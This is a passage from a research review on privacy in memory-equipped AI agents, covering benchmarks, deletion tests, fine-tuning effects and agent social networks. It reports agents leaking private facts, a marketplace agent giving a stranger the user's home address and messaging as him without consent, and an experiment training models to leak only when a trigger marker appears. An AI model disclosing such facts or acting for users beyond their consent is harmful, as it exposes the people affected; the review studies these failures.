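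Goel and Gurevych gave the agents the contents of the applications as text in most of their tests, but they also had Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 operate the applications on screen. On screen, Opus leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message or other output, and Sonnet in 8 of 10. These samples are small, and one of the cases is debatable. A user asked Opus to send Nora the remaining items on a to-do list. All 12 items were unticked, and Opus sent them all, including entries about a vet and a plumber. The benchmark counts this as a violation, although Opus did what the user literally asked.

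### One agent over a series of tasks

PrivacyBench, which Staab and colleagues published with PrivacyFlow, simulates an office agent that works for the same people day after day as new messages arrive. It has 986 sequences of four to eight tasks across email, calendar, notes and social media. Each private fact has a list of people who may know it. The agent never sees that list, and the files contain no words like "confidential", so it has to infer who may know what from the surrounding messages. This makes PrivacyBench one of the most direct tests of whether agents can make this judgment from context alone.

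Without special help, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, completing 89.5% of individual tasks but only 52.9% of whole sequences without a violation. The sequence figure is close to the 51% given by the formula above (0.895⁶). Kimi K2 did worst, with 68.1% of tasks and 13.0% of sequences free of violations. Both were useful assistants, with average task scores of 0.97 for Gemini and 0.89 for Kimi out of 1.

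Between 86% and 92% of the leaks happened in tasks where the agent did what the user wanted, so a user who checks only whether the task got done would miss most of them. Staab and colleagues saw the same pattern in a pilot with OpenClaw, where 67 of 87 privacy failures occurred in successfully completed tasks. In one of them, the agent scheduled a meeting to dismiss an employee and revealed a covert investigation to that employee.

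Gemini 3.8 Flash came first in PrivacyBench and last in AgentCIScope. The different tasks probably explain much of this, but Gemini models also wrote PrivacyBench and judged its results, and Staab and colleagues acknowledge that biases may remain. Because the rankings differ so much, a single benchmark is a poor basis for choosing an agent.

### Several people sharing one system

When a team uses the same agent, a fact can reach the wrong person without leaving the system. *PiSAs* tests this with 265 scenarios in which a team must make a decision, such as assigning work or discharging a patient. Each fact has one label for whether it should affect the decision and another for which team members may know it. For instance, a scheduler may need to know that someone is unavailable from 10 to 11, but not that the reason is a medical appointment.

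The researchers compared a single agent that sees everything with a system in which each person has an agent that must ask the other agents for information. The table gives percentages for four of the eight models. "Improper facts" is the share of facts that should play no part in the decision but that the agents gathered or passed on in at least one of three runs.

| Model | Single agent: improper facts | Completeness | Correct decisions | Separate agents: improper facts | Completeness | Correct decisions |
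|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3 | 90.6 | 76.3 | 11.9 | 69.4 | 41.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8 | 97.0 | 73.7 | 9.2 | 53.9 | 59.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3 | 98.7 | 83.3 | 11.4 | 67.5 | 71.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5 | 96.7 | 61.5 | 47.5 | 60.4 | 39.3 |

With a single agent, GPT-6 Astra used the fewest facts improperly and Kimi K2.5 the most. Dividing the information among separate agents reduced violations for every model in the table, but the agents missed many facts they needed. Claude Fable 5.1 benefited most, since its violations fell by 29 points while its correct decisions fell by only 12.

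These figures are not directly comparable with leak rates in messages, because *PiSAs* counts the facts an agent collects before it decides, even if nobody reads them. This is arguably the better measure for the September question, because the harm comes from the agent taking the surgery into account.

The benchmark also shows which facts agents are most likely to use when they shouldn't. As a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol used only 0.2% of personal facts that had nothing to do with the task. It used 35.7% of private details attached to something it needed, like the medical appointment, and 42.9% of facts that seemed relevant but should not have counted. The surgery is a fact of this last kind, and an agent is likely to use it because it has an obvious bearing on who should travel in September.

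Giving separate GPT-5.6 Sol agents both private and shared memories made their work more complete, but it also exposed more restricted facts. Completeness rose by 14 to 25 points, depending on the privacy instruction. Under the strictest instruction, improper facts in messages between agents fell from 9.9% to 6.4%, so a test that checked only the messages would have recorded an improvement. But the share of restricted facts that reached somebody who should not have them rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, because the agents now read from memory what they had previously asked each other for, and they had written much of it where the wrong people could find it.

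### Memories that come up in the wrong conversation

Using a memory can also be inappropriate when the user is the only person in the conversation. Someone who once told an assistant about failing at school may not want it to bring that up when they ask about a rash. The information has moved from one context to another, even though nobody new has learned it.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 conversations of this kind. Each combines a question with 4 to 16 memories, some from an unrelated part of the user's life. A model fails if an irrelevant memory clearly affects at least one of three answers. In another 100 conversations, a good answer requires a memory, so a model can't do well on both sets by ignoring its memories.

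| Model | Irrelevant memory affected the answer (%) | Failed to use a needed memory fully (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 91.0 | 12.0 |

The median failure rate with irrelevant memories was 53%. Qwen3 was worst at leaving them out and GPT-5.2 was best, but it ignored useful memories in nearly a quarter of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 came closest to both leaving out irrelevant memories and using relevant ones. The two abilities were only weakly related across the 18 models, which suggests developers could improve one without losing the other.

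Another 200 conversations tested whether a stored belief or trait sways an answer that should be objective, and the median failure rate was 97.8%. This is more a reasoning error than a privacy violation, but it is relevant to the September case, where a stored fact about a person could distort a judgement that should rest on other grounds.

The failure rates are high partly because Pulipaka and colleagues selected conversations that had already caused failures in other models. Random pairings of memories and questions produced between a twelfth and a half as many failures with irrelevant memories. Most memories in ordinary use are probably more like the random ones. Cases are difficult when the memory and the question share a theme, and software that searches by meaning tends to select those memories.

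The researchers also tried filtering memories before the model saw them. Admitting only memories above a high threshold of similarity to the question cut failures with irrelevant memories from 50% to 0%, but raised failures to use a needed memory from 20% to 97%. Having another model choose the memories had smaller effects, reducing failures with irrelevant memories from 50% to 31% and raising failures to use a needed one from 19% to 27%.

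*HUSH-Bench* (2026) focuses on sensitive information that users disclosed in the past. Access to memory consistently led assistants to bring up this information uninvited, though how often depended on the model and the software around it. When a user explicitly invited an assistant to use a disclosure, it did so more often, but it also went beyond the invitation more often, and its answers were no more helpful. Permission to use a fact, such as the employee's permission to use information about her surgery to arrange cover, therefore needs a limit that the assistant will observe.

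### Getting agents to apply what they know

If agents know the norms but fail to apply them, a reminder should help. The effects of reminders vary widely. General instructions to protect privacy changed the share of PrivacyBench tasks without a violation by at most 3.2 points, and slightly lowered it for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In *CI-Work*, having GPT-5 consider the roles of sender and recipient before acting reduced violations from 27.8% to 22.1%, but also reduced the share of needed information it conveyed from 93.0% to 84.9%.

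Goel and Gurevych had much more success by telling three agents to name the recipient, and the norms that apply to that recipient, before writing anything. Among attempted tasks, average leakage fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of tasks in which the agents included everything needed rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. The instruction contained no information about the individual case, so the agents must already have had much of the knowledge they needed.

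The tasks probably explain the difference. Most of Goel and Gurevych's scenarios involve a vague request that an agent can answer by sending a whole list, and the agent only has to think about the recipient to see that this is wrong. *CI-Work* mixes needed and private details in long documents, so the agent has to judge each one. A reminder can make an agent consider the recipient, but it doesn't help if the agent can't tell which details to share.

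Goel and Gurevych also tried using a separate model to remove private details from finished messages. The share of tasks with leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share with messages that included everything needed fell from 63.3% to 22.5%, because the filter had no information about what the task required. The filter in the MemJoin experiments had that information and avoided this problem.

PrivacyFlow is a more elaborate attempt to make a model use its knowledge. It works in stages before the agent acts:

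1. The model rates how sensitive each item is and looks for information moving from one context to another.
2. It plans the task and notes where each item came from, why somebody created it and what each recipient already knows.
3. It simulates what each recipient could deduce by combining the new information with that knowledge.
4. It compares each flow with the norms of the original context.
5. It approves the plan, revises it to reveal less, blocks it or asks the user.

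A separate copy of the model then carries out the approved plan. The third stage is meant to catch combinations like those in the MemJoin cases. In the pilot, for example, a meeting agenda that mentioned "remediation actions" would have let a manager work out that they were under a confidential audit.

The table shows the effect on whole sequences of tasks for four of the six models.

| Model | Sequences without a violation (%) | Average task score (0 to 1) |
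|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6 → 81.7 | 0.85 → 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9 → 75.1 | 0.97 → 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3 → 75.3 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 → 58.8 | 0.89 → 0.78 |

Since the same model does the planning and the work, these gains must come from what the model had already learned. But achieving them with Gemini 3.8 Flash took 3.9 times as long and used 2.9 times as much text per sequence. Some models also left the decision to the user. Approval requests occurred in 89.4% of tasks with GPT-5.4, compared with 3.1% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another model played the user and mostly agreed, so the experiment doesn't show how real people would respond to so many requests.

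Staab and colleagues traced 200 of the remaining failures, all with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and found that 90% began in the first two stages, where the model judges how sensitive an item is and how much of it the task needs. In half of the 200 cases, the plan gave more detail than necessary, such as a full street address when the recipient only had to confirm a postcode. GPT-5 made the same error in CIMemories. So agents do fail to apply norms they know, and deliberation corrects much of that, but they also misjudge how much detail a norm allows, even after deliberating. Training on such judgements, as in PrivacyAlign, is one possible remedy for the second problem.

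### A reported incident

All the people in these experiments are fictional. A case from ordinary use shows what a wrong disclosure can lead to, although one case can't show how common such disclosures are. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press story of 19 October, describes how Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Without telling him, Muse agreed a deal and gave the buyer his home address. The buyer came to the house late at night, and Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb and the buyer later made amends, and Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong.

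*An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) describes how Muse gave a buyer Robb's address before Robb had accepted an offer or agreed on a time. Sellers normally give out an address after doing both, so Muse violated the transmission principle. The article uses the case to ask how much access agents should have, but an agent that arranges a collection needs the address, and the buyer is the right person to receive it. A benchmark that only lists who may know each fact, as PrivacyBench does, would probably have counted this disclosure as correct.

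## Whether agents can discard what they should not keep

An agent can't misuse a fact that it no longer has. In the surgery example, if no trace of the operation had remained after April, nobody would have to rely on the agent's judgement in September. But an agent can correctly identify a fact it should discard, delete the record that contains it, and still have the fact.

Suppose that on 3 March the agent saves a note reading "Surgery on 17 March, back on 7 April, arrange cover." A weekly summary then mentions the surgery, and the search software indexes both the note and the summary. After the handover goes well, the agent saves a skill for arranging medical leave, with this case as its worked example. On 8 April, with the employee back, the agent deletes the note.

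| Record | What it contains | After the agent deletes the note |
|---|---|---|
| Her email | The surgery, in her own words | Still in the manager's mailbox |
| Note | The surgery and the dates | Gone |
| Weekly summary | "Cover arranged for her surgery" | Unchanged |
| Search index | Text and embeddings of the note and the summary | The summary's entry remains, and so does the note's until the software updates the index |
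| Saved skill | Her dates and the word "surgery" in the example | Unchanged |
| Log | The command that wrote the note, with its full text | Unchanged |

Forgetting the surgery could mean that the agent no longer mentions it, that no stored copy of the fact remains, or that nothing the agent does depends on it. An instruction never to mention the surgery might keep the agent quiet while leaving every copy in place. Even after every copy is deleted, the surgery might still influence decisions. If the agent had written "avoid long trips for her this year" in the manager's planning notes, that line would count against her in September without mentioning an operation.

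Each meaning needs its own check. Lin and colleagues recommend measuring whether the agent still uses the fact, inspecting the records derived from it, and testing the agent's behaviour again later. They warn that an agent that doesn't use a fact may still retain information derived from it.

### Deleting only the original

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had seen a secret and then had it deleted with agents that had never seen it. The secrets were invented codes, so an agent was very unlikely to guess one. In the main experiment, software copied the text of all the records into a summary, then deleted the record containing the code but not the summary. A tester then asked the agent for the code once. Qwen2.5-7B gave the exact code in 68% of 200 cases, while the agents that had never seen it gave it in none.

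The summary was a word-for-word copy, so the code survived. In a quarter of the cases, the code was split across several records, and the model never reconstructed it. In the other cases, the model recovered 91% of the codes.

Another experiment made the parts easier to combine. Each code consisted of a region, a word and a number, which the memory held separately along with the rule for joining them. Three small models rebuilt the whole code in 62% to 99% of cases, although no record contained it. When the number was missing, they never produced the whole code but still gave the region in at least 66% of cases. An audit that searched the memory for the complete code would have found nothing, whether or not the number was stored.

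An audit of the agent's answers can go wrong too. In one test, the models were asked to give the code in a format that the scoring software didn't read. Mistral and Phi-3 scored zero, even though about three-quarters of their replies contained the code.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, used summaries written by a model, which leave things out. They planted random codes such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829 in chat histories, deleted them in various ways, and tried to extract them with direct questions, indirect questions and fake debugging commands. Their Forgetting Residue Score is the share of codes that these questions still recover, measured separately for original records and for summaries. The worse of the two counts:

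**residue = max(share recovered from originals, share recovered from summaries)**

With Gemma 3 12B and summaries of key personal facts, the residue was 21% both before any deletion and after the software deleted only the originals. With GPT-4o-mini, it was 22% after the same deletion. The residue fell to zero for both models when the software also rewrote the summaries from the cleaned text, removed the code from them or replaced the code with "[REDACTED]".

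The summaries had mostly left out the codes before anyone deleted the originals, and the deletion didn't remove the codes that remained, so the 21% figure doesn't show that deletion worked in the other 79% of cases. The figure could be higher for ordinary private facts, because a summary is probably more likely to keep an employee's surgery than a random string. The deletion test was also small, with 50 chat histories, and it counted only exact matches.

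Coding agents in everyday use also leave copies of what they delete. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three command-line agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In all three, deleting a memory file left its text in the session transcript, which records the conversation and the commands the tool ran. In the tests, a script issued the commands in place of the model, so the result reflects how the software works, and a model with better judgement would have left the same copy. All three tools also load text from the transcript into the model's input when a user resumes a session, so a deleted note could come back that way.

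### Asking an agent to forget

Most users have no access to the records and can only ask the agent to forget something. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when they do in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* Their benchmark, BEMULA, has 50 synthetic conversations spread over many sessions, with 135 requests to forget. Some requests concern a single fact, such as a home address, and others a whole category, such as all medical information.

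Each conversation has a second version in which small talk replaces the requests. An agent gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it knew the fact in that version, so it can't score well by having a poor memory. The researchers also check whether the agent still remembers unrelated facts, and they try five ways of extracting the deleted fact, including role play and yes-or-no guesses. The table gives some of the results, in percent.

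| Memory system and model | Requested facts forgotten | Unrelated facts kept | Extraction attempts resisted | Requests passed on every question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40.6 | 74.0 | 35.7 | 1.5 |
| Whole history in the input, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 53.6 | 46.0 | 32.9 | 0.7 |
| LangMem, GPT-5.6 Luna | 37.9 | 20.0 | 25.6 | 0 |
| A-MEM, GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 59.3 | 24.7 | 0 |
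| Mem0, GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 80.0 | 4.7 | 0 |

No combination of memory system and model passed more than 2 of the 135 requests (1.5%). This measure is very strict, because a request passes only if the agent correctly answers about a dozen questions on it and three on unrelated facts. But the scores in the other columns, which use less strict measures, are also poor.

Most of the memory systems did little or nothing when asked to forget something. The simplest one, which stores messages and searches them, stored the request as another message. In an office, "Please forget that she had surgery" would add another record of the surgery. Mem0 can update its entries, but when it failed, it usually stated the fact the user had asked it to forget.

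Other systems deleted or withheld too much. LangMem with GPT-5.6 Luna deleted facts that no request had mentioned, such as the user's street address. Its score of 20.0 for unrelated facts also reflects a weak memory, since it could recall only half of the facts tested even without any requests. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the whole history in its input, it could only withhold facts, not delete them. It also withheld unrelated facts, answering "I don't have that information" in 66 of its 81 failures on them.

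Systems did best when the user replaced an old value with a new one. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 62% of the time. But the old value stayed in memory, and no system resisted more than 30.5% of attempts to extract it. Requests covering a category or a period, such as "everything about her absence", were the hardest because the relevant facts were scattered over many entries.

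### Facts that other records imply

Even if an agent could find and delete every copy of a fact, including every summary and skill made from it, other records might still reveal it, as the four harmless conversations about Mara did in MemJoin. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters after a deletion. The researchers hid 456 secrets in 15 fictional conversations, each lasting one to three months. One or more messages state each secret outright, and about eight others support it without stating it.

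The researchers tested for two kinds of recovery. They asked the assistant about the secret and let it search its memory as usual. They also gave the same model all the surviving records that supported the secret, to check whether the memory still contained the answer. The results below are for a memory that stores every message word for word, and the ranges cover four models.

| What the researchers deleted | Assistant recovers the secret by its own search (%) | Model recovers it from the surviving records (%) |
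|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91–95 | 94–100 (range for all memory systems) |
| The messages stating the secret | 57–60 | 96–99 |
| Those messages and ten others that a model chose | 8–11 | 41–46 |

After the larger deletion, the memory still contained enough to work out the secret in over 40% of cases, even though a user who asked the assistant about it would usually conclude that the assistant had forgotten. That share ranged from 39% to 76% across all five memory systems.

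Ten deletions should have been more than enough, because removing a secret required deleting only three messages on average and never more than five. The hard part was finding the right messages. In one case, the user asks the assistant to forget that the company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. Four facts together reveal this secret: the hiring, the firm's ownership, the marriage and the husband's job. Two messages support each fact, and deleting both messages for any one fact would be enough. The search found one message for each of two facts, and the model deleted them, but a second message still supported each fact.

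The search looks for records that resemble the request, but a dinner invitation doesn't resemble a request about a contract. In a smaller set of tests, retrieving 60 candidate messages instead of 20 reduced recovery by 12.5 to 23.9 points.

The researchers built these trails on purpose, and nobody knows how common they are in real offices. They also used multiple-choice questions, which are easier than working out a secret without hints. Still, in the surgery example, the three-week absence and the hospital's letter about parking form a short trail. Deleting the letter would break the trail, but somebody may need it to claim the parking fee.

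### Decisions that outlast the record

Some memory systems mark a record as withdrawn but keep it so that people can later check what the rules were. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five such systems with policies that an organisation had replaced. In one scenario, an old policy allows staff to send personal information to outside vendors, a new one forbids it, and someone then asks an agent whether an export may go ahead.

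Two of the systems returned both policies, Graphiti by default and mem0 when the researchers switched off its usual filter. Both ranked the old policy first, and neither passed on the mark showing that it had been withdrawn. Agents using nine models took the forbidden action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. The rate ranged from 0% to 94.4% across scenarios and was highest for exporting personal information. It fell to zero when the software removed withdrawn records before the agent read anything.

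That remedy stopped working once an agent had saved a decision based on the old policy. The researchers took runs on Graphiti in which an agent had made the forbidden choice. They stored that decision in the memory and gave a new agent a related task, keeping the filter on so the new agent never saw the old policy. When they wrote the decision directly into the memory, the new agent made the forbidden choice in 71.6% of runs, rising to 83.1% by the third such task. The filter let the stored decision through because nobody had withdrawn it.

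The effect was much smaller when the decision went through Graphiti's normal process for taking in text, which discarded most of these decisions. The share of runs in which the new agent made the forbidden choice then rose from 7.5% to 12.8%. The decision stayed in force in 22 runs, and the new agent followed it in 19 of them. The earlier, higher figures are the better guide for a company that deliberately logs what its agents decide, as many will want to do for auditing.

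The line in the manager's planning notes about avoiding long trips works in the same way. Deleting every mention of the surgery from the records would leave that line in place, and a search for "surgery" wouldn't find it.

### What provenance can do

To find that line, the software needs a record of what the agent had read when it wrote it. Ohrimenko turns this idea into a definition of deletion. If a message m was in the model's input when it wrote a reply, then the reply depends on m, and so does anything the model later writes with that reply in its input:

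**Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′), for every reply m′ written with m in the input**

Deleting m then means deleting everything in Dep(m). The definition also covers paraphrases and decisions, because it doesn't require anyone to judge whether a reply reveals the fact. In one of Ohrimenko's examples, a user says that they live in Paris and later asks to have that deleted. Removing the two messages that mention Paris isn't enough, because a reader can still work out the city from two later replies, which the definition also covers.

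However, this approach deletes too much. If a model reads the whole history each time, all four replies in a conversation of four questions and four replies depend on the first message, so deleting that message means deleting every reply, including any that have nothing to do with it. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, therefore gives the model only the most relevant earlier messages. An agent that loads its entire memory for every task would have the same problem on a larger scale, because deleting one fact would mean deleting nearly everything the agent wrote afterward.

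Rebuilding summaries can recover some of the loss. When Saleh and colleagues had the software remove every summary that drew on the deleted record and rewrite it from the remaining records, no agent recovered a secret. They call this an idealised upper limit, because their benchmark records every source of every summary. A saved skill would be harder to rebuild if it came only from the run that had to be deleted.

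Provenance also can't identify records that merely support the same fact. In MemCut, the software had removed everything derived from the messages stating the secret, but the model could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets across the five memory systems. The supporting messages didn't come from the secret, so no record of sources would connect them to it. If the manager mentions the operation again in a new email, that email has no recorded link to the old one either.

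All this favours the view that software has to enforce the norms. Even an agent that had learned perfectly when to forget could delete only the copies it knew about, and programmers decide whether it can find the rest. But choosing which harmless record to give up, as with the parking letter, still takes judgement.

### Noticing that the purpose has ended

Provenance shows what to delete once someone has decided that a fact should not be kept. None of these five tests measures whether an agent can make that decision unprompted. Saleh and colleagues and Chen and colleagues had software delete the secrets, the users in BEMULA and MemCut asked for deletion, and Shen and colleagues supplied a new policy to replace the old one.

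The closest test that Xie and colleagues discuss is Memora, in which facts go out of date as a conversation develops and nobody asks the agent to forget them. An agent loses points for relying on an outdated fact. But Memora doesn't test whether the old fact can still be extracted, so an agent could do well without deleting anything.

Shen and colleagues provide a little evidence on whether memory systems detect that a policy has been withdrawn. In some runs, they gave the systems ordinary text explicitly stating that one policy had replaced another, and left each system to mark the old one as withdrawn. Zep did so in six of nine scenarios and Graphiti in four, while cognee, langmem and mem0 never did.

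The surgery entry is a harder case because "Surgery on 17 March" stays true and no later message contradicts it. To notice that the reason for keeping it has ended, the agent has to know what the entry was for and recognise from "I'm back and have picked everything up again" that this purpose has ended. It also has to check that nothing else requires keeping the entry, such as a legal hold like the one that stopped OpenAI from deleting chats.

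A test of this ability could use paired conversations, as BEMULA does. An agent would work through several simulated months in an office where nobody mentions deletion. In one version, the employee returns on 7 April and takes her work back. In the other, she is still away because the hospital postponed her operation. The agent should delete the entry and everything made from it if she is back, and keep what it needs if she isn't. If an agent had to handle both versions correctly to score, one that always deleted or never deleted would score zero.

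If the agent is unsure, it could ask the employee when she returns whether it may delete the entry. She would only have to give one short answer, but the agent would still have to notice that her return was the time to ask.

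## Whether learned norms last

Suppose the office agent handles the surgery example perfectly in the spring: it keeps the operation out of the shared folder, asks the employee on her return whether it may delete its entry, and then deletes every copy. By September, the company has trained the model further on its own customer conversations. Other agents now post in the team's channel, the agent has six more months of conversations in its memory, and a new manager words requests differently. None of these changes gives the agent permission to tell the team about an operation. If it starts doing so anyway, its behavior in the spring did not predict its behavior in September.

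Written rules seem more likely to last than learned norms, because a rule's text stays the same until somebody edits it. Those who favour learning need evidence that norms in a trained model are similarly durable.

### Later training

Companies often fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Collapse* that this can make a model much more likely to share private information, even if no training example violates anyone's privacy.

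For the main experiment, the researchers wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally useful answers. In one, the assistant asked before using emails, files or logs from elsewhere. In the other, it decided for itself what to use, which was also proper for a personal assistant. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the same models on each set of answers, then tested them on situations outside the office. They tested tool use with PrivacyLens, where the models chose an agent's next step from a record of its actions, and memory with CIMemories.

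Models that had learned to ask before using information lost less than 1.5% of their original accuracy. Those that had learned to use it without asking lost an average of 70.2% on PrivacyLens and 15% on CIMemories. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, lost 98.1% on PrivacyLens.

Some ordinary training data had a similar but weaker effect. The table shows the percentage change in PrivacyLens accuracy, relative to each model's original score.

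| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about emotional situations | −20.4 | −24.3 |
| The same, with irrelevant demographic details about the user | −22.1 | −33.3 |
| The same, with demographic and financial details | −24.2 | −28.5 |
| Customer support conversations | −18.9 | −17.1 |
| Code that prints its internal variables for debugging | −18.8 | −20.2 |

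Fine-tuning on school maths problems did no measurable damage, so fine-tuning isn't harmful in itself. Goel and colleagues suspect that the debugging code taught the models to treat any information available to them as something they could reveal.

Ordinary tests did not detect the problem. After fine-tuning on emotional or customer support conversations, the models' scores on a test of harmful agent behaviour changed by at most 2%, and their general knowledge held steady or improved.

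PrivacyLens's original cases are all improper disclosures, so these results show that the models became more permissive, but not whether they could still tell proper disclosures from improper ones. The models are also old, and newer ones may retain privacy norms better.

To repair the damage, Goel and colleagues scored each training example by whether it pushed the model's internal activity towards or away from the pattern that accompanied private answers. The worst-scoring examples tended to be conversations in which the user gave a long personal account of their feelings and the assistant echoed them. Removing the worst 10% of the emotional conversations cut GPT-4o-mini's loss from 24.3% to 14.9% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 20.4% to 11.1%, so more than half of the loss remained. In the main experiment, replacing half of the self-directed answers with ones that asked first cut GPT-4o-mini's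 loss from 98.1% to 65%.

Another experiment suggests a better remedy, although the researchers present it as a security risk. They trained models to take information without asking only when a request began with a particular marker, and to ask first otherwise. These models leaked more when the marker was present and behaved normally without it. A model can apparently learn that a permission applies only in one setting, as long as the training examples indicate the setting. The half-and-half mixture didn't indicate it, which may be why it helped so little.

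### The company an agent keeps

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and reply to each other. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a similar site with 2,533 agents running on GPT-5 and two smaller versions of it. Each agent had a profile of the fictional person it worked for, with about 97 details on matters such as health, money and work. The agents posted freely for 25 simulated days, and another model judged whether each message revealed something private from its author's profile.

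Replies revealed private details 12.8% of the time when the previous reply had, and 1.6% of the time when it hadn't. Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that disclosure is contagious. In an office, an agent that saw another team's agent post a colleague's diagnosis might be more likely to mention the surgery.

However, the comparison doesn't control for what a thread is about. More than 16% of messages leaked in the community for introductions, compared with under 2% in those about memory and tools. Suppose that 5% of replies are in threads where 16% of messages leak, that the rest are in threads where 1% leak, and that the agents ignore each other completely. The chance of a leak straight after another leak would then be

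**(0.05 × 0.16² + 0.95 × 0.01²) ÷ (0.05 × 0.16 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 7.9%**

and the chance after a clean reply would be 1.6%. Topic alone could therefore produce nearly a fivefold difference, because a leak is a sign that the thread is one in which agents leak. The 5% and 1% are invented, so the calculation can't show how much of the real difference comes from imitation. It does show that the eightfold figure is a poor measure of it.

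There is also some evidence against simple imitation. Goel and colleagues put up to 256 examples of an overeager assistant into models' input, without fine-tuning, and found no significant effect on privacy. The examples were model answers rather than posts by other agents, so the two results can both be right.

In a more controlled experiment, Priyanshu and colleagues placed one agent at a time in a frozen copy of the site. They tested seven models and varied how many communities contained planted posts in which other agents chatted about their own users, from none to all. Telling the agent not to disclose private information reduced GPT-5's leaking messages by 79%, from 2,296 to 482, but GPT-4o's by only 20%, from 2,624 to 2,102. These totals combine every level of planting, so they don't isolate the effect of the planted posts. The researchers describe their leak counts as an upper bound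 because their judge only approximates what was appropriate.

They suggest that controlling which communities an agent joins may protect people better than changing its profile. A company could easily do this by deciding which channels its agent can read and post in.

### A loop through the agent's memory

An agent can also collect more private information without any change in its norms, because its memory changes what people tell it. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) includes a simulated conversation in which a user mentions changing shifts. In a later session, the assistant assumes that the user works shifts. The user confirms this and adds a new detail, which the assistant also stores.

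The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 play 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes, such as age, income and disability, taken from a US census survey. Each user made 80 requests to an assistant. In one version, the assistant could read summaries of the earlier sessions. In the other, the software wrote the same kind of summaries, but the assistant never saw them. A model then tried to infer the attributes from each set of summaries. Averaged over four assistant models, it got 59.3% right when the assistant could read the summaries and 53.3% when it couldn't. Some attributes are easy to guess by choosing the most common answer, so the difference between these figures matters more than their size.

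The extra disclosures came after the assistant's first reply. Users stated an attribute in about 21% of their opening messages, with or without memory. In later messages, they did so 18.5% of the time with memory and 12.1% without. To test for a feedback loop, Kaneko and colleagues removed every mention of certain attributes from the assistant's replies for ten sessions. First disclosures of those attributes fell 2.3 times as much as the effect on the next message alone would predict. Each mention therefore seems to lead to further mentions as well as an immediate answer from the user.

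Users couldn't easily keep the model from learning their attributes, because correcting a wrong guess reveals the right answer and refusing to discuss something can reveal it too. In runs where the simulated users avoided stating their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss it 21% of the time, compared with 7% for those with insurance. After a refusal, the model was more often right about uninsured users (41% instead of 27%) and less often right about insured ones (71% instead of 90%).

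People seem to respond to memory in a similar way, although the evidence is more limited. In a pilot with eight people, the model inferred more new attributes about each person when the assistant's memory was on. *Tailored to you* (2026), which followed users over time, found that an assistant with memory led them to share more opinions and personal experiences.

Kaneko and colleagues compared two remedies that a provider could apply. The first is to anonymise each summary before the software stores it. The second is to instruct the assistant not to state, assume or ask about personal attributes unless the user raises them. The table gives averages for two of the assistant models. Helpfulness and continuity with earlier sessions are scored from 1 to 5.

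| Version | Attributes inferred (%) | Replies mentioning an attribute (%) | Helpfulness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53 | 31 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory | 58 | 54 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Memory, summaries anonymised | 51 | 39 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Memory, assistant instructed | 53 | 12 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

Both remedies cancelled the extra leakage. The instruction preserved most of the gain in continuity, but anonymising lost most of it because the assistant couldn't refer back to what the software had removed. Kaneko and colleagues therefore recommend changing how the assistant responds.

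That is good advice for a user who wants an assistant that remembers them, but it suits the employee in the surgery example less well. If the agent asks her manager whether she is still recovering, his answer may add to its record of her health, and she gains nothing from the agent remembering it. The instruction might stop the agent from asking, but it doesn't remove what is already stored. It is better for her if the details are removed before storage, even if her manager has to repeat himself.

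### The wording of the question

Rewording a question about an information flow doesn't change the flow, so it shouldn't change the answer. *LLM-CI* (Shvartzshnaider, Duddu and Lacalamita, 2024) tested this on ten models with 8,712 descriptions of smart devices sharing data. In one, a sleep monitor sends its owner's location to the local police with the owner's consent. Nine of the models rated each description on a five-point scale in response to 11 wordings of the question, such as "indicate the extent to which this scenario is acceptable" and "rate how acceptable this scenario is".

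For about a quarter of the questions in the larger of two datasets, a model's answers to different wordings of the same question had a variance between 0.5 and 1. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, a model that answered "somewhat unacceptable" to half of the wordings and "somewhat acceptable" to the other half would have a variance of 1.

Shvartzshnaider and colleagues responded by counting an answer as the model's norm only if the model gave it for most of the wordings. This makes the measurement more reliable but does not make the model more consistent, and an agent normally gets a request in only one wording.

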